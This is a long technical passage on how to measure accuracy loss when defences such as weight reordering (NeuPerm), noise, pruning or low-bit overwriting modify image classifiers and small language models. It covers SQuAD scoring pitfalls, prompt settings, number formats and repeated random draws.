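A judge model is most useful for answers that change after a weight modification. It can distinguish a correct answer with extra words, such as "Denver Broncos won", from one that names the wrong team, provided that the same unmodified judge marks the answers from both checkpoints and its prompt doesn't identify which came from the modified one.

### Encoders that point to a span

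BERT and its relatives are encoders, which read the question and passage together and produce scores instead of text. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the model gives every token *i* a score sᵢ for being the first token of the answer and a score eᵢ for being the last. A program then finds the pair of positions with the highest sum,

span score = max (sᵢ + eⱼ), with i ≤ j

and copies the text between them. PaddleNLP, a library for language processing, limits this span to 30 tokens by default.

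This setup resembles an ImageNet test. It needs no prompt or stopping rule, and a change in the weights affects the result only when a different span gets the highest score. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results on the squad_v2 config and validation split of squad_v2* reports a baseline of 75.66% exact match and 78.62% F1 for a BERT-base checkpoint on SQuAD 2.0. For RoBERTa-base, a later encoder of similar design, Hugging Face lists 79.94% and 82.95%.

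As with ImageNet, a tester can sometimes work out from a score's decimals how many questions were used. RoBERTa's unrounded exact match of 79.9393% is impossible with 11,873 questions, but it equals 9,488 out of 11,869. The evaluation probably left out four questions, which could explain a small mismatch when a tester tries to reproduce the score.

A user has to fine-tune the general BERT checkpoint before it can answer SQuAD questions, and this training may repair damage from a defence applied earlier. To measure that damage, the tester should apply the defence to a checkpoint that has already been fine-tuned and run it without further training. A good result on BERT is weak evidence about a generative model, which can make errors while writing that a model that picks a span from the passage cannot.

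### The no-answer threshold

Version 2.0 adds a decision about whether to answer at all. An encoder usually makes it with a special token at the start of the input, whose two scores add up to a no-answer score. The program gives no answer when

no-answer score − best span score > τ

where τ is a threshold. PaddleNLP sets it to 0 by default. Rajpurkar and colleagues worked with a predicted probability that the question has no answer, and chose the threshold that gave each model the best F1 on the development set.

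A weight modification can change whether the model answers a question, even if the model still finds the right spans. Suppose the difference on the left is −0.3 for some question, so the model answers it. If the modification raises the no-answer score by 0.4, the difference becomes +0.1 and the model abstains. Abstaining is correct only if the question has no answer.

These errors and corrections can cancel out. If the shift makes the model abstain on 200 answerable questions that it used to get right and on 200 unanswerable ones that it used to get wrong, the total exact match stays the same, but the score on answerable questions falls by 3.4 pp and the score on unanswerable ones rises by the same amount. The official script reports these scores as HasAns and NoAns, and a test of a defence should include both.

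The main result should use the baseline's τ both before and after the modification, because someone who downloads a cleaned checkpoint will normally keep the published threshold. A second result with a newly chosen τ helps explain any drop in accuracy. If the drop disappears, the modification only shifted the no-answer scores. Otherwise, the model has become worse at finding answers or at recognising questions without one. The tester should choose the new τ using training questions, not the development set.

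The script can also search for the best threshold itself and report the resulting scores as `best_exact` and `best_f1`. These are poor measures of damage. The search starts from the score of a model that never answers, which is right on all 5,945 unanswerable questions:

5,945 / 11,873 = 50.07%

Neither "best" score can fall below 50.07% on the full development set, however badly a defence damages the model. The ordinary scores have a similar weakness. The script deletes punctuation, so a broken model that writes only exclamation marks counts as abstaining on every question and scores 50.07%. Version 1.1 has no unanswerable questions, so the same model would score 0 there.

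### Prompting a generative model

A generative model such as Llama-3.2-1B writes its answer after a prompt, so the tester has to fix more settings than for an encoder and record all of them:

1. The exact text of the prompt, including line breaks.
2. The number of worked examples in it, which ones they are and their order.
3. The decoding method, usually greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.
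4. The rule for stopping and the maximum length of the output.
5. The rule for extracting the answer from the output.
6. Whether the prompt uses a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's in models trained for conversation.
7. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, and its version.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the weights unchanged and measured how several of these choices affected scores on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

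| What changed | Model and test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length, from 8 to 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.08% | 93.18% |
| Extraction rule, applied to the same outputs | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.59% | 90.37% |
| Order of the same five examples | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt format and scoring method | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 21.1% | 77.2% |

These models are larger than the small models this section covers, and the tests differ from SQuAD, so the effects won't be the same size here. But even a hundredth of the smallest range in the table would be about 0.3 pp, more than the accuracy losses that many defences report.

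A length limit is less likely to cut off an answer on SQuAD than on maths problems. Qwen3-8B needed about 290 tokens for an average maths solution, and a 256-token limit cut it off on 59.2% of the problems. A SQuAD answer takes only a few tokens, so the usual problem is that the model keeps writing after it has answered. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B is trained only to continue text, so it may write another question after a correct answer. If it adds 20 words to a correct two-word answer, F1 is 4/24, or 0.17. A common remedy is to cut the output at the first line break, but the score then depends partly on how reliably the model starts a new line. A weight modification can change this without affecting the model's ability to find answers.

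Extraction rules can make a model's score too low or too high. The loosest rule in Verma's comparison did worst because it often picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) reports more basic failures in models of around a billion weights. Some listed every answer option instead of choosing one, which inflated their scores until the team applied a stricter rule, and one often returned its own instructions as the answer. A tester who saves the complete outputs can apply a corrected rule to both checkpoints later without running the models again.

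Worked examples in a prompt usually show a model the format of an answer, but they can also lower a small model's accuracy. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when two solved examples were included in the prompt as ordinary text. The 3B model's accuracy fell to 36.6% under one of four wordings. The loss disappeared when the same examples were presented as earlier turns of a conversation.

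Chat formatting does not help every model, though. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding a chat template to 200 maths questions lowered accuracy on all six models. In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 scored 0.31 with a plain instruction format and 0.21 with its own chat format on one collection of tasks. On another collection, the scores were 0.34 and 0.35 respectively. Verma also found that the gap between two ways of scoring MMLU was 56 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A tester therefore has to find a suitable format for each checkpoint by experiment.

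The choice of engine can change a model's score even when everything else stays the same. Verma cites *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of how engines affect reproducibility, in which one model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Part of the variation came from different default settings, which a tester can correct.

Using the same settings before and after modification removes much of this variation, but a bad prompt can still distort the measured loss, as poor preprocessing can on ImageNet. A model that only just follows the format may lose far more accuracy than it would with a better prompt. If the prompt is so poor that the model rarely answers correctly, the model has few correct answers to lose and the test will miss real damage. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025) found that the choice of prompt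 alone can materially change leaderboards, so it could also change a ranking of defences.

A reasonable procedure is to choose two or three prompts that work well for the unmodified model on training questions, then test both the unmodified and defended checkpoints with every prompt. If a defence lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points with one prompt and 2 percentage points with another, readers need both figures.

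Published baselines are less helpful here than on ImageNet. NVIDIA's *Model Information* reproduces Meta's exact-match scores for its base models, which were given one worked example in the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B scored 49.2%, Llama-3.2-3B 67.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 77%. Meta used an internal evaluation library, so others can only approximate its setup, and a gap of a few points from its scores may be harmless. However, Gilkarov and Dubin report a baseline F1 of only 18.09% for the 1B model. F1 cannot be lower than exact match on the same answers, so their exact match was at most 18.09%, far below Meta's 49.2%. Their paper gives neither the prompt nor the rule for extracting answers, so the gap remains unexplained.

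### Two common implementations

Many researchers run such tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program with published prompts and numbered task versions. Its SQuAD task uses SQuAD 2.0. The prompt contains the article's title, the passage and the question, followed by "Answer:", and the model generates text until the first line break. The harness separately computes the probability that the model would continue with "unanswerable" and uses this as the no-answer probability.

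It then passes the answers to a scoring function that, according to Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SQuAD v2*, wraps the official script and returns 13 values. Two details make the headline scores misleading for a generative model:

- The default no-answer threshold is 1.0. The script abstains only when the no-answer probability exceeds the threshold, and no probability can exceed 1, so this never happens.
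- The only correct response to an unanswerable question is an empty text. A model that writes "unanswerable" gets 0, even though the harness uses this very word as the answer in its worked examples.

A model that attempts every question and gets half of the answerable ones right has a HasAns exact match of 50%, an overall exact match of 25% and a `best_exact` of at least 50.07%. If a defence breaks a tenth of the model's correct answers, HasAns falls by 5 pp and the overall score by 2.5 pp, while `best_exact` may hardly change. A paper that reports only "exact match on SQuAD" could therefore make the loss look half as large as it is on answerable questions. HasAns, or a separate run on SQuAD 1.1, is the better main measure for this kind of model.

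The *SQuAD* test in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, instructs the model to write "unanswerable" when the passage has no answer, and uses that word as the reference answer. An output that scores 0 in the harness can therefore score 1 in Inspect. Either program works for a before-and-after comparison, but a baseline from one can't be compared with a modified checkpoint's score from the other.

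### What SQuAD can show today

SQuAD no longer distinguishes between strong models. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results on the squad_v2 config of squad_v2* reports 88.10% exact match and 91.16% F1 on version 2.0 for DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder far smaller than current leading models. People scored 86.3% and 89.0% on the same development set. Much of the remaining error is disagreement over wording and labels, so a difference between two models near the top is little evidence of which one reads better.

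Models may also have seen SQuAD text in training. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several large text collections for SQuAD passages. They cut the passages from 1,000 test entries into overlapping 50-character pieces and called an entry "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the collection.

| Text collection | Dirty SQuAD entries |
|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 40.1% |
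| Common Crawl, 2025-08 | 33.0% |
| The Pile | 2.8% |
| Common Crawl, 2025-05 | 2.7% |

For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions, and the passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy. A dirty entry therefore shows that a model trained on the collection could have been trained on the passage, but not that its training included the question and answer. The low figures may be underestimates, because the search required identical characters. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia, yet only 2.8% of the entries counted as dirty, perhaps because editors had changed the articles or the two copies used different formatting. SQuAD's training questions have been public since 2016, and some developers may have deliberately included them in training.

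If a model gives the same answer from memory before and after its weights are changed, that answer doesn't affect the measured change in accuracy. Wrong ImageNet labels cancel out in the same way. But the weight change might affect memorised answers more or less than answers found by reading. A tester can get some idea of this by asking the unmodified model the questions without their passages. Those it still answers correctly don't require reading, and the tester can compute the drop in accuracy separately for the rest.

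SQuAD is well suited to detecting changes in a small model's reading and short answers. If Llama-3.2-1B gets about half the questions right, a defence could still turn thousands of correct answers wrong, and many of those were probably close decisions. SQuAD hardly tests arithmetic, longer texts or following instructions, so it can't show whether the model has become worse at them.

### Tests that catch other damage

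Perplexity is the cheapest addition. It measures how well a model predicts each token of an ordinary text from the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no prompt or extraction rule. It also uses the probability of every token, so it can detect a change too small to alter any answer. Testers usually compute it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Results are comparable only if they use the same text, tokenizer and context length.

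Heavy damage to a model clearly raises its perplexity. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) used GPTQ, a common quantisation method, to round the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to fewer bits. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 11.01 in the original 16-bit format to 11.96 at about 4 bits per weight, 15.20 at about 3 bits and 357.69 at about 2 bits. With another method in the same comparison, perplexity was only 22.58 at about 2 bits, so the damage does not depend on the number of bits alone.

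The tests can disagree when the changes are milder. *LogbQuant* (2026) quantised Llama-3.2-1B to 8 bits in two ways, once with evenly spaced values and once with logarithmically spaced ones. ARC-Challenge has harder science questions than ARC-Easy, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

| Test | Unmodified | 8-bit, even spacing | 8-bit, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.84% | 34.80% | 37.67% |
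| ARC-Challenge | 37.03% | 36.01% | 37.12% |
| PIQA | 74.65% | 74.86% | 74.54% |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 10.05 | 10.33 | 10.12 |

On PIQA the evenly spaced version looks slightly better than the original. On MMLU it loses 3.04 percentage points, almost a quarter of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Perplexity rises by only 2.8%, which many readers would consider negligible.

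*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) also concludes that perplexity is not a reliable sign that a quantised model makes the same decisions as the original. The choice of test matters too, because a test is useful for measuring damage only if the unmodified model scores well above chance. On Winogrande, which asks a model to choose between two possible meanings of a sentence, a Llama model with 3 billion weights fell from 52.8% to 51.6% after quantisation. Random guessing scores 50%, so the model had only 2.8 pp to lose before reaching chance, and the small drop is poor evidence that quantisation did little harm.

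Reasoning tests can reveal errors that build up over a long answer, whereas SQuAD answers are only a few tokens long. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) compressed MobileLLM-Pro-Instruct-1B to 2-bit weights, with retraining to limit the loss. The original model solved 709 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, while one compressed version solved 630 (a loss of 6.0 pp) and another solved 453 (19.4 pp). The team also used GSM8K to choose a training setting, so the losses on unseen problems might be somewhat larger. Two-bit weights are a much more drastic change than most defences make, but the experiment shows that a 1B model can score high enough on GSM8K for a drop in accuracy to be visible.

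Reasoning isn't always the first ability to suffer. When Verma tested a 4-bit Qwen3-14B, its GSM8K score rose by 0.61 pp, its MMLU score fell by 0.70 pp, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 3.04 pp. The HumanEval drop was a net loss of only five problems out of 164, and a 4-bit Mistral-7B showed no such loss. Neither result supports a general rule about which abilities are most fragile.

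*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) deals with the problem by running WikiText-2 perplexity alongside five tests, including GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval. IFEval uses a program to check whether the model followed instructions, such as writing a minimum number of words, so it complements SQuAD well for conversational models. For a 1B model, a practical minimum is SQuAD 1.1, perplexity and one test with longer answers. GSM8K or IFEval can be that test if the checkpoint has been trained to follow instructions. A base model may score so low on both that any further loss wouldn't show.

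## Applying the modification: bits, layers, number formats and random draws

Once the tester has a reliable baseline, they can change the weights. Descriptions such as "overwrites low-order bits" or "adds random noise" don't specify how many bits or how much noise, in which layers, in which number format or with which random numbers. These choices can determine whether the model still works, and sometimes whether the saved file differs from the original at all.

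### How far a weight can move

In 32-bit format (float32), overwriting low-order bits can change a weight only by a limited amount. Let E be the exponent field and F the 23-bit fraction field, each read as a whole number. Adding 1 to F increases the weight's magnitude by 2^(E − 127) / 2²³.

The lowest k bits of F hold a number between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1, so overwriting them changes F by at most 2ᵏ − 1 and the weight by at most

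|Δw| ≤ 2^(E − 127) × (2ᵏ − 1) / 2²³

The weight itself is at least 2^(E − 127), so the exponent cancels and the relative change is

|Δw| / |w| ≤ (2ᵏ − 1) / 2²³ < 2^(k − 23)

Each extra bit doubles this bound. Most weights change by less than the bound, because the new bits rarely differ from the old ones by the maximum. If the old and new bits are both random, the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square weight is 1/√14, or about 27%, of the bound.

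| Lowest bits overwritten | Largest possible change | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0002% | 0.00005% |
| 12 | 0.05% | 0.013% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 19 | 6% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 23 | 100% | 27% |

The change in a weight depends on the new bit values as well as the number of bits replaced. Random bits move a weight up or down, by a third of the maximum possible change on average. Zeros always move it towards zero, by half the maximum on average, so the layer's weights shrink overall. Flipping every bit also moves a weight by half the maximum on average, but in either direction. Foundjem and colleagues' formula for the change uses only the new bits, so it is correct only if the old bits were all zero. The general formula uses the difference between the new and old bits.

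A rough calculation shows why small values of k do no visible harm. A unit sums many weighted inputs, some positive and some negative. If the weight errors are random, the relative error of the sum is about the same as that of a typical weight, however many inputs there are. Errors also accumulate across layers. If they are independent, 50 layers multiply the error by about √50, or 7. The final scores would then be off by about 0.1% for 12 bits, 1.5% for 16 and 12% for 19. For 23 bits, the error would be almost twice as large as the signal. Real networks have normalisation and skip connections, so these figures are only a guide.

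In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) zeroed the lowest bits of every weight, adding one bit at a time until ImageNet accuracy fell by more than 1%. The limit was 18 bits for ResNet101 and DenseNet121, 19 for ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50, and 20 for VGG16. Zeroing that many bits changes each weight by at most 3% to 12.5%, depending on the network. When Dubin replaced all 23 mantissa bits in the convolutional layers, accuracy collapsed in most of his networks.

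Mei and Stamp's limits are approximate. The baseline accuracy for ResNet50 is 78.40% in their text but 72.60% in their summary table. In the same table, ResNet18 loses 1.3 pp at a depth that was supposed to reduce accuracy by less than 1%. A threshold of 1% is also far too loose to support a claim that a defence reduces accuracy by less than 0.1 pp.

The point at which accuracy collapses depends on the model and the task. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) flipped the low-order bits of every weight in several small models that classify Android apps as harmful or harmless. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, lost almost no accuracy until they flipped 22 bits per weight, then fell to nearly random guessing. Its accuracy rose slightly again at around 30 bits, so a tester cannot assume that more damage always lowers accuracy.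 A two-class task also tolerates larger errors than ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because a moderate error in the scores is less likely to put a wrong class on top.

A test can miss the collapse if it changes too few weights. Foundjem and colleagues wrote test data into up to 23 bits per weight and never lost more than 0.78 pp, or 4 of their 512 examples. But at 23 bits, their larger file filled only about 4% of the weights in BERT's encoder layers. The overall change in the weights was at most 8.5% across their four models, compared with about 27% if they had overwritten every weight. Their result doesn't show that a model keeps its accuracy when all the fraction bits in every weight are overwritten.

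### The number format of the file

The calculation so far assumes that all 23 fraction bits contain information, which is often untrue of language models. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), developers typically store these models' weights in a 16-bit format, either float16, with 10 fraction bits, or bfloat16, with 7. Wang, Lan and colleagues surveyed the models on Hugging Face in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (2025) and found that bfloat16 takes up the most storage and is standard for large language models. More models use float32 than any other format, but many of them are small or not language models.

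A bfloat16 number is the first 16 bits of a float32 number, with the same sign bit and eight exponent bits. When a program loads a bfloat16 file as float32, it fills the other 16 bits with zeros. A defence that overwrites the lowest 12 or 16 bits then changes only these zeros. The test will probably show no loss of accuracy, but the modification may disappear when someone converts the model back to bfloat16.

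A weight stored in bfloat16 as 0.0200195 becomes 0.0200272 when it is loaded as float32 and its lowest 12 bits are set to one. The nearest bfloat16 numbers are 0.0200195 and 0.0201416, so converting back to bfloat16 restores the original exactly. The same happens to every ordinary weight when k, the number of low bits overwritten, is 15 or less. With k = 16, cutting off the extra bits still restores every weight, but rounding to the nearest value moves about half the weights up by one step if the new bits are random.

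Finding no accuracy loss after overwriting 16 bits in float32 is no evidence about a defence that changes a bfloat16 file. In bfloat16, overwriting the lowest k bits can change a weight by almost 2^(k − 7) times its value. Overwriting three bits can therefore change a weight as much as overwriting 19 bits in float32, and overwriting seven replaces the whole fraction. In float16 the limit is 2^(k − 10) times the weight's value, except for weights smaller than about 0.00006 in magnitude, which the format stores less precisely.

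Foundjem and colleagues recommend a depth of 19 bits for float32 and suggest capping the depth at the number of fraction bits in shorter formats. Their proof that the overwritten bits reveal nothing still holds with the cap, but a depth setting of 19 would then replace all 7 fraction bits in bfloat16 or all 10 in float16. This is equivalent to replacing all 23 fraction bits in float32, the depth at which most of Dubin's networks failed.

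The format named in a file can also overstate the precision of its weights. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) compressed each byte position of popular models separately, which shows which bytes hold information. The language model T5-base is a float32 file, but its two lowest bytes compressed to nothing, so its weights have only bfloat16 precision. In XLM-RoBERTa, another float32 file, the lowest byte compressed to nothing and the next to 37.5% of its size, or three bits out of eight, which suggests that the weights were once float16. In BERT, all three bytes that hold the fraction were almost incompressible.

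A tester can check whether float32 weights were converted from a 16-bit format by counting those whose lowest 13 bits (for float16) or 16 bits (for bfloat16) are all zero. A true float32 file has hardly any. The example code on Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* page loads the model without specifying a number format, so the format depends on the library's default, which is risky to rely on.

Rounding can cancel random noise in the same way. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart. If a defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 and saves the result in bfloat16, about 46% of the weights near 0.02 return to their old values. In float32, practically none would. The safest procedure is to save the modified checkpoint in the format that users will run, reload it, compare it with the original bit by bit, and measure accuracy on the reloaded file.

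### Which weights change

To interpret or repeat a modification, a reader needs to know:

1. Which layers it changes and which it leaves out, including embeddings, the classifier head, biases and batch-normalisation values.
2. What share of the stored weights differ afterwards, and what total the share refers to.
3. Which number format the tester used for loading, modification, saving and testing.
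4. How strong the modification is, with any noise given relative to each layer's weights.
5. Whether the defender recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics, and on what data.
6. How many random draws the tester made, with the seed and score of each.

By default, Foundjem and colleagues change only the large matrices in the encoder layers. They exclude the embeddings, the table in which a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and the classifier head, the final layer that produces the scores. In BERT-base, the encoder matrices hold 85 million of about 110 million parameters, or 77%. The accuracy result applies to changing those matrices, and overwriting the rest as well could reduce accuracy more.

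Errors in the output layer are a particular concern because no later layer can compensate for them. Raghapur and Stamp made deliberately damaging changes to an 8-bit version of a small network. Changes to the hidden layers hardly reduced its accuracy, but 13 changes to the output layer cut it almost to chance. Random changes would do far less harm, but this difference is still a reason to test the output layer separately. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) reports separate runs that change the output layer, the hidden layers and the whole model.

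Some models have shared embeddings, meaning they use the same table to read tokens and to score them. Llama-3.2-1B is one of these, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-3.2-1B* page. In such a model, excluding the embeddings also excludes the output layer, and changing them affects both the input and output layers.

A method can process more weights than it changes. If it replaces one bit of each weight with a random bit, about half the weights stay the same, because the new bit has an even chance of matching the old one. With k random bits per weight, a fraction of about 1/2ᵏ stays the same. A method described as "modifying all weights" in one bit position may therefore change only about half of them.

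### Noise relative to each layer

Overwriting bits changes each weight in proportion to its size, but random noise usually has the same standard deviation everywhere. Suppose the weights in one layer have a typical size of 0.1 and those in another 0.005. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is then 1% of the first layer's weights and 20% of the second's. A useful figure for each layer is

relative noise = standard deviation of the noise / root-mean-square weight of the layer

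The same noise setting can be mild for one model and destructive for another. Weights also vary greatly in size within a model. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that 12 of the 256 possible exponent values cover almost 99.9% of the weights in the language models they examined, and 17 cover the same share in an image model. Each exponent step doubles the size, so 17 neighbouring values span a factor of about 130,000. Noise of a fixed size therefore hardly affects the largest weights and completely replaces the smallest.

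The strength of the noise also varies widely between papers. Foundjem and colleagues tried standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.0001, while Gilkarov and Dubin tried 0.0001 to 0.1. The ranges overlap only at 0.0001, so the first team's finding that noise barely reduces accuracy is compatible with the second's finding that it destroys the model.

### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses the means and variances stored in the checkpoint. The publisher's training run calculated them with the original weights, so they may no longer match the activations after a modification.

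Writing zeros into the lowest 19 bits shows the problem. It shrinks the average weight by about 2%, so a convolutional layer's output x becomes roughly 0.98x. The next batch-normalisation step still uses the old mean μ and standard deviation σ:

(0.98x − μ) / σ

If the defender recomputes the statistics, they become 0.98μ and 0.98σ, and the shrinkage cancels:

(0.98x − 0.98μ) / (0.98σ) = (x − μ) / σ

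Real weights don't all shrink by the same factor, so recalibration removes only the common part of the error. It requires images but no labels. The program runs the images through the modified network, records each channel's mean and variance, and stores the new values without changing the weights.

Recalibration can make a defence look much better, so a paper must state whether it was part of the method. A defence that depends on recalibration needs data, which a user who has only the checkpoint may not have. The recalibration images, like those used to tune a defence, should not come from the validation set. The paper should also report the number of images and their preprocessing.

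A fair test includes four scores: the original and modified checkpoints, each with the old batch-normalisation statistics and with recomputed ones. Recomputing the statistics can change the accuracy of an unmodified model, for example if the new images are cropped differently from the training images. Without a score for the original model with recomputed statistics, a reader might credit the defence with a gain that came from the new statistics. VGG without batch normalisation and models such as Llama don't store these statistics, so they don't need this control.

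### Repeating a random modification

A method that uses random numbers produces a different checkpoint each time. Some draws may disturb important weights more than others, so one good result doesn't show that the next user's file will work. Rounding and overwriting with a fixed pattern produce the same checkpoint every time, so one run is enough to test the modification itself.

Foundjem and colleagues' overwriting pattern depends on a secret key and a number that changes with each run. They used a single run seed throughout and reported an average accuracy gain of 0.10 percentage points across several models. This average doesn't show how much one model's accuracy would vary from key to key.

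The mean accuracy over many random draws shows what users get on average. The worst draw matters most when a cleaning program runs separately on every user's machine, because an unlucky user could get a result that bad. If a publisher instead cleans a checkpoint once and distributes that file to everyone, the accuracy of that particular draw matters most, and the publisher can measure it before release. The publisher can legitimately discard a bad draw, as long as it chooses between draws using separate data and then measures the final accuracy on the test set.

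Ten draws are enough to reveal large variation but not rare failures. If a fraction q of all draws are bad, the chance of seeing at least one in n draws is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 10, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 40%, and the tester would need 59 draws to raise it to 95%. The worst score tends to fall as draws are added, so it means little without the number of draws. Publishing every score lets readers calculate the mean, the spread and the worst case.

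### NeuPerm on four image classifiers

NeuPerm, Gilkarov and Dubin's reordering method, changes a large share of a network's weights without changing the function the network computes. It draws a separate random order for each suitable pair of layers. In convolutional networks it reorders whole filters, and if batch normalisation lies between the two layers, its values must be reordered to match. The accuracy of the ResNets and DenseNet-121 did not change, which indicates that the stored means and variances moved correctly with their channels.

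NeuPerm reorders only the layers inside each residual block of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 because these models have skip connections. DenseNet-121 has similar limits. VGG-11 has no skip connections, so NeuPerm can reorder every layer.

The paper mentions ImageNet, SQuAD and CIFAR-10 as validation datasets. Gilkarov and Dubin measured clean accuracy on ImageNet for the image classifiers and on SQuAD for Llama-3.2-1B. They used CIFAR-10 only to prepare infected models and give no accuracy results for it.

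These are their ImageNet results in percent:

| | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights moved by NeuPerm | 76 | 80 | 88 | 100 |
| Baseline accuracy | 74.434 | 80.844 | 81.904 | 69.046 |
| After NeuPerm | 74.434 | 80.844 | 81.904 | 69.044 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.0001 | 74.380 | 80.816 | 81.900 | 69.046 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 74.020 | 48.778 | 81.600 | 68.950 |
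| Noise, 0.01 | 14.850 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 61.350 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1% of weights pruned | 69.156 | 55.412 | 77.094 | 59.826 |
| 5% of weights pruned | 36.116 | 0.824 | 4.494 | 45.474 |

NeuPerm left the accuracy of three networks unchanged and reduced VGG-11's by 0.002 percentage points, a net loss of one correct classification in 50,000 images. All four baseline accuracies are within 13 images of PyTorch's published figures, so there is no sign of a mismatched checkpoint or a preprocessing error. These results are strong evidence that reordering preserves the top-1 accuracy of these networks.

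The comparison with noise is harder to interpret. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered accuracy by only 0.304 pp in ResNet-101 but by more than 32 pp in ResNet-50, although the two have similar designs. ResNet-50 may have smaller weights in some important layers, or the noise may have disturbed its batch-normalisation values. The paper does not report the size of the noise relative to each layer's weights or say which parameters received it, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right.

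Pruning also looks worse in Gilkarov and Dubin's results than in other work. Mei and Stamp could remove 33% of ResNet50's weights before accuracy fell by more than 1%, because they always removed the smallest. Gilkarov and Dubin removed 1% and lost 25.4 pp. They probably chose the weights at random, since their pruning results on Llama varied widely between runs, which would not happen if they had removed the smallest weights each time. Their table therefore shows that random pruning without repair is a poor defence, but it is weak evidence about pruning by size.

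Gilkarov and Dubin describe the ImageNet scores as means of ten runs with a standard deviation below 0.1, but the third decimals make this doubtful. One run on 50,000 images always gives a multiple of 0.002 percentage points, so its third decimal is even. The mean of ten different runs would have an odd third decimal about half the time. In the table, 12 noise and pruning scores have a third decimal other than zero, and it is even in all 12. If the scores were means of ten different runs, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 4,000. They probably come from one draw per setting, or from ten repeats of the same draw. If so, the small standard deviation shows that the evaluation is stable, but not how much the scores vary between random draws.

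The instructions for Gilkarov and Dubin's code list the noise scale, pruning fraction, number of repeats, device and batch size among the settings, but no random seed or choice of layers. Saving the seed and score of each draw would answer the question.

### NeuPerm on Llama-3.2-1B

In Llama-3.2-1B, NeuPerm reorders the attention heads, which are parallel units that collect information from earlier tokens, and the units of the ordinary layers between the attention layers. Groups of heads share some weights, so the heads in each group have to move together. Gilkarov and Dubin count 889 million moved weights out of 1.5 billion, or about 60%. NVIDIA lists 1.23 billion parameters for the model, which would make the share 72%. The larger total probably counts the shared embedding table twice. The number of moved weights is the same either way, so a paper should give both that number and the total.

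The team ran the model in float16 and again reports ten runs per setting, but this time the results clearly differ between draws. The last column below is estimated from the average gap between the mean and the lowest of ten normally distributed values, which is 1.54 standard deviations.

| Treatment | Mean F1 on SQuAD | Standard deviation | Estimated worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.09% | – | – |
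| NeuPerm | 18.01% | 0.2 pp | 17.7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.0001 | 17.19% | 0.9 pp | 15.8% |
| Noise, 0.001 | 22.0% | 5.2 pp | 14.0% |
| Noise, 0.01 or 0.1 | 0% | – | – |
| 1% of weights pruned | 20.05% | 6.1 pp | 10.7% |
| 5% of weights pruned | 12.68% | 3.3 pp | 7.6% |

Pruning 1% of the weights raises the mean score by almost 2 pp, but the worst of ten draws would probably score about 7 pp below the baseline. NeuPerm has by far the smallest spread, which is better evidence in its favour than the difference in means.

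The gains from noise and pruning probably came from changes in how the model formats its answers or when it stops writing, since random damage is unlikely to make a model better at reading. The unmodified model also scored far below Meta's published figure, so F1 may depend more on formatting than on reading in this test. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that brings the baseline close to Meta's figure would be more informative than adding draws to this one.

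Gilkarov and Dubin summarise NeuPerm's accuracy losses as being on the order of 0.01%. This overstates the loss for the image classifiers, which was at most 0.002 pp, and understates the measured loss for Llama, which averaged 0.08 pp, with individual draws varying by about 0.2 pp. Llama's true average loss could still be 0.01 pp or even zero, but ten draws are too few to establish that. With this much variation, it would take about 1,600 draws to reduce the standard error of the mean to 0.005 pp.

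## Counting changed answers and separating them from numerical noise

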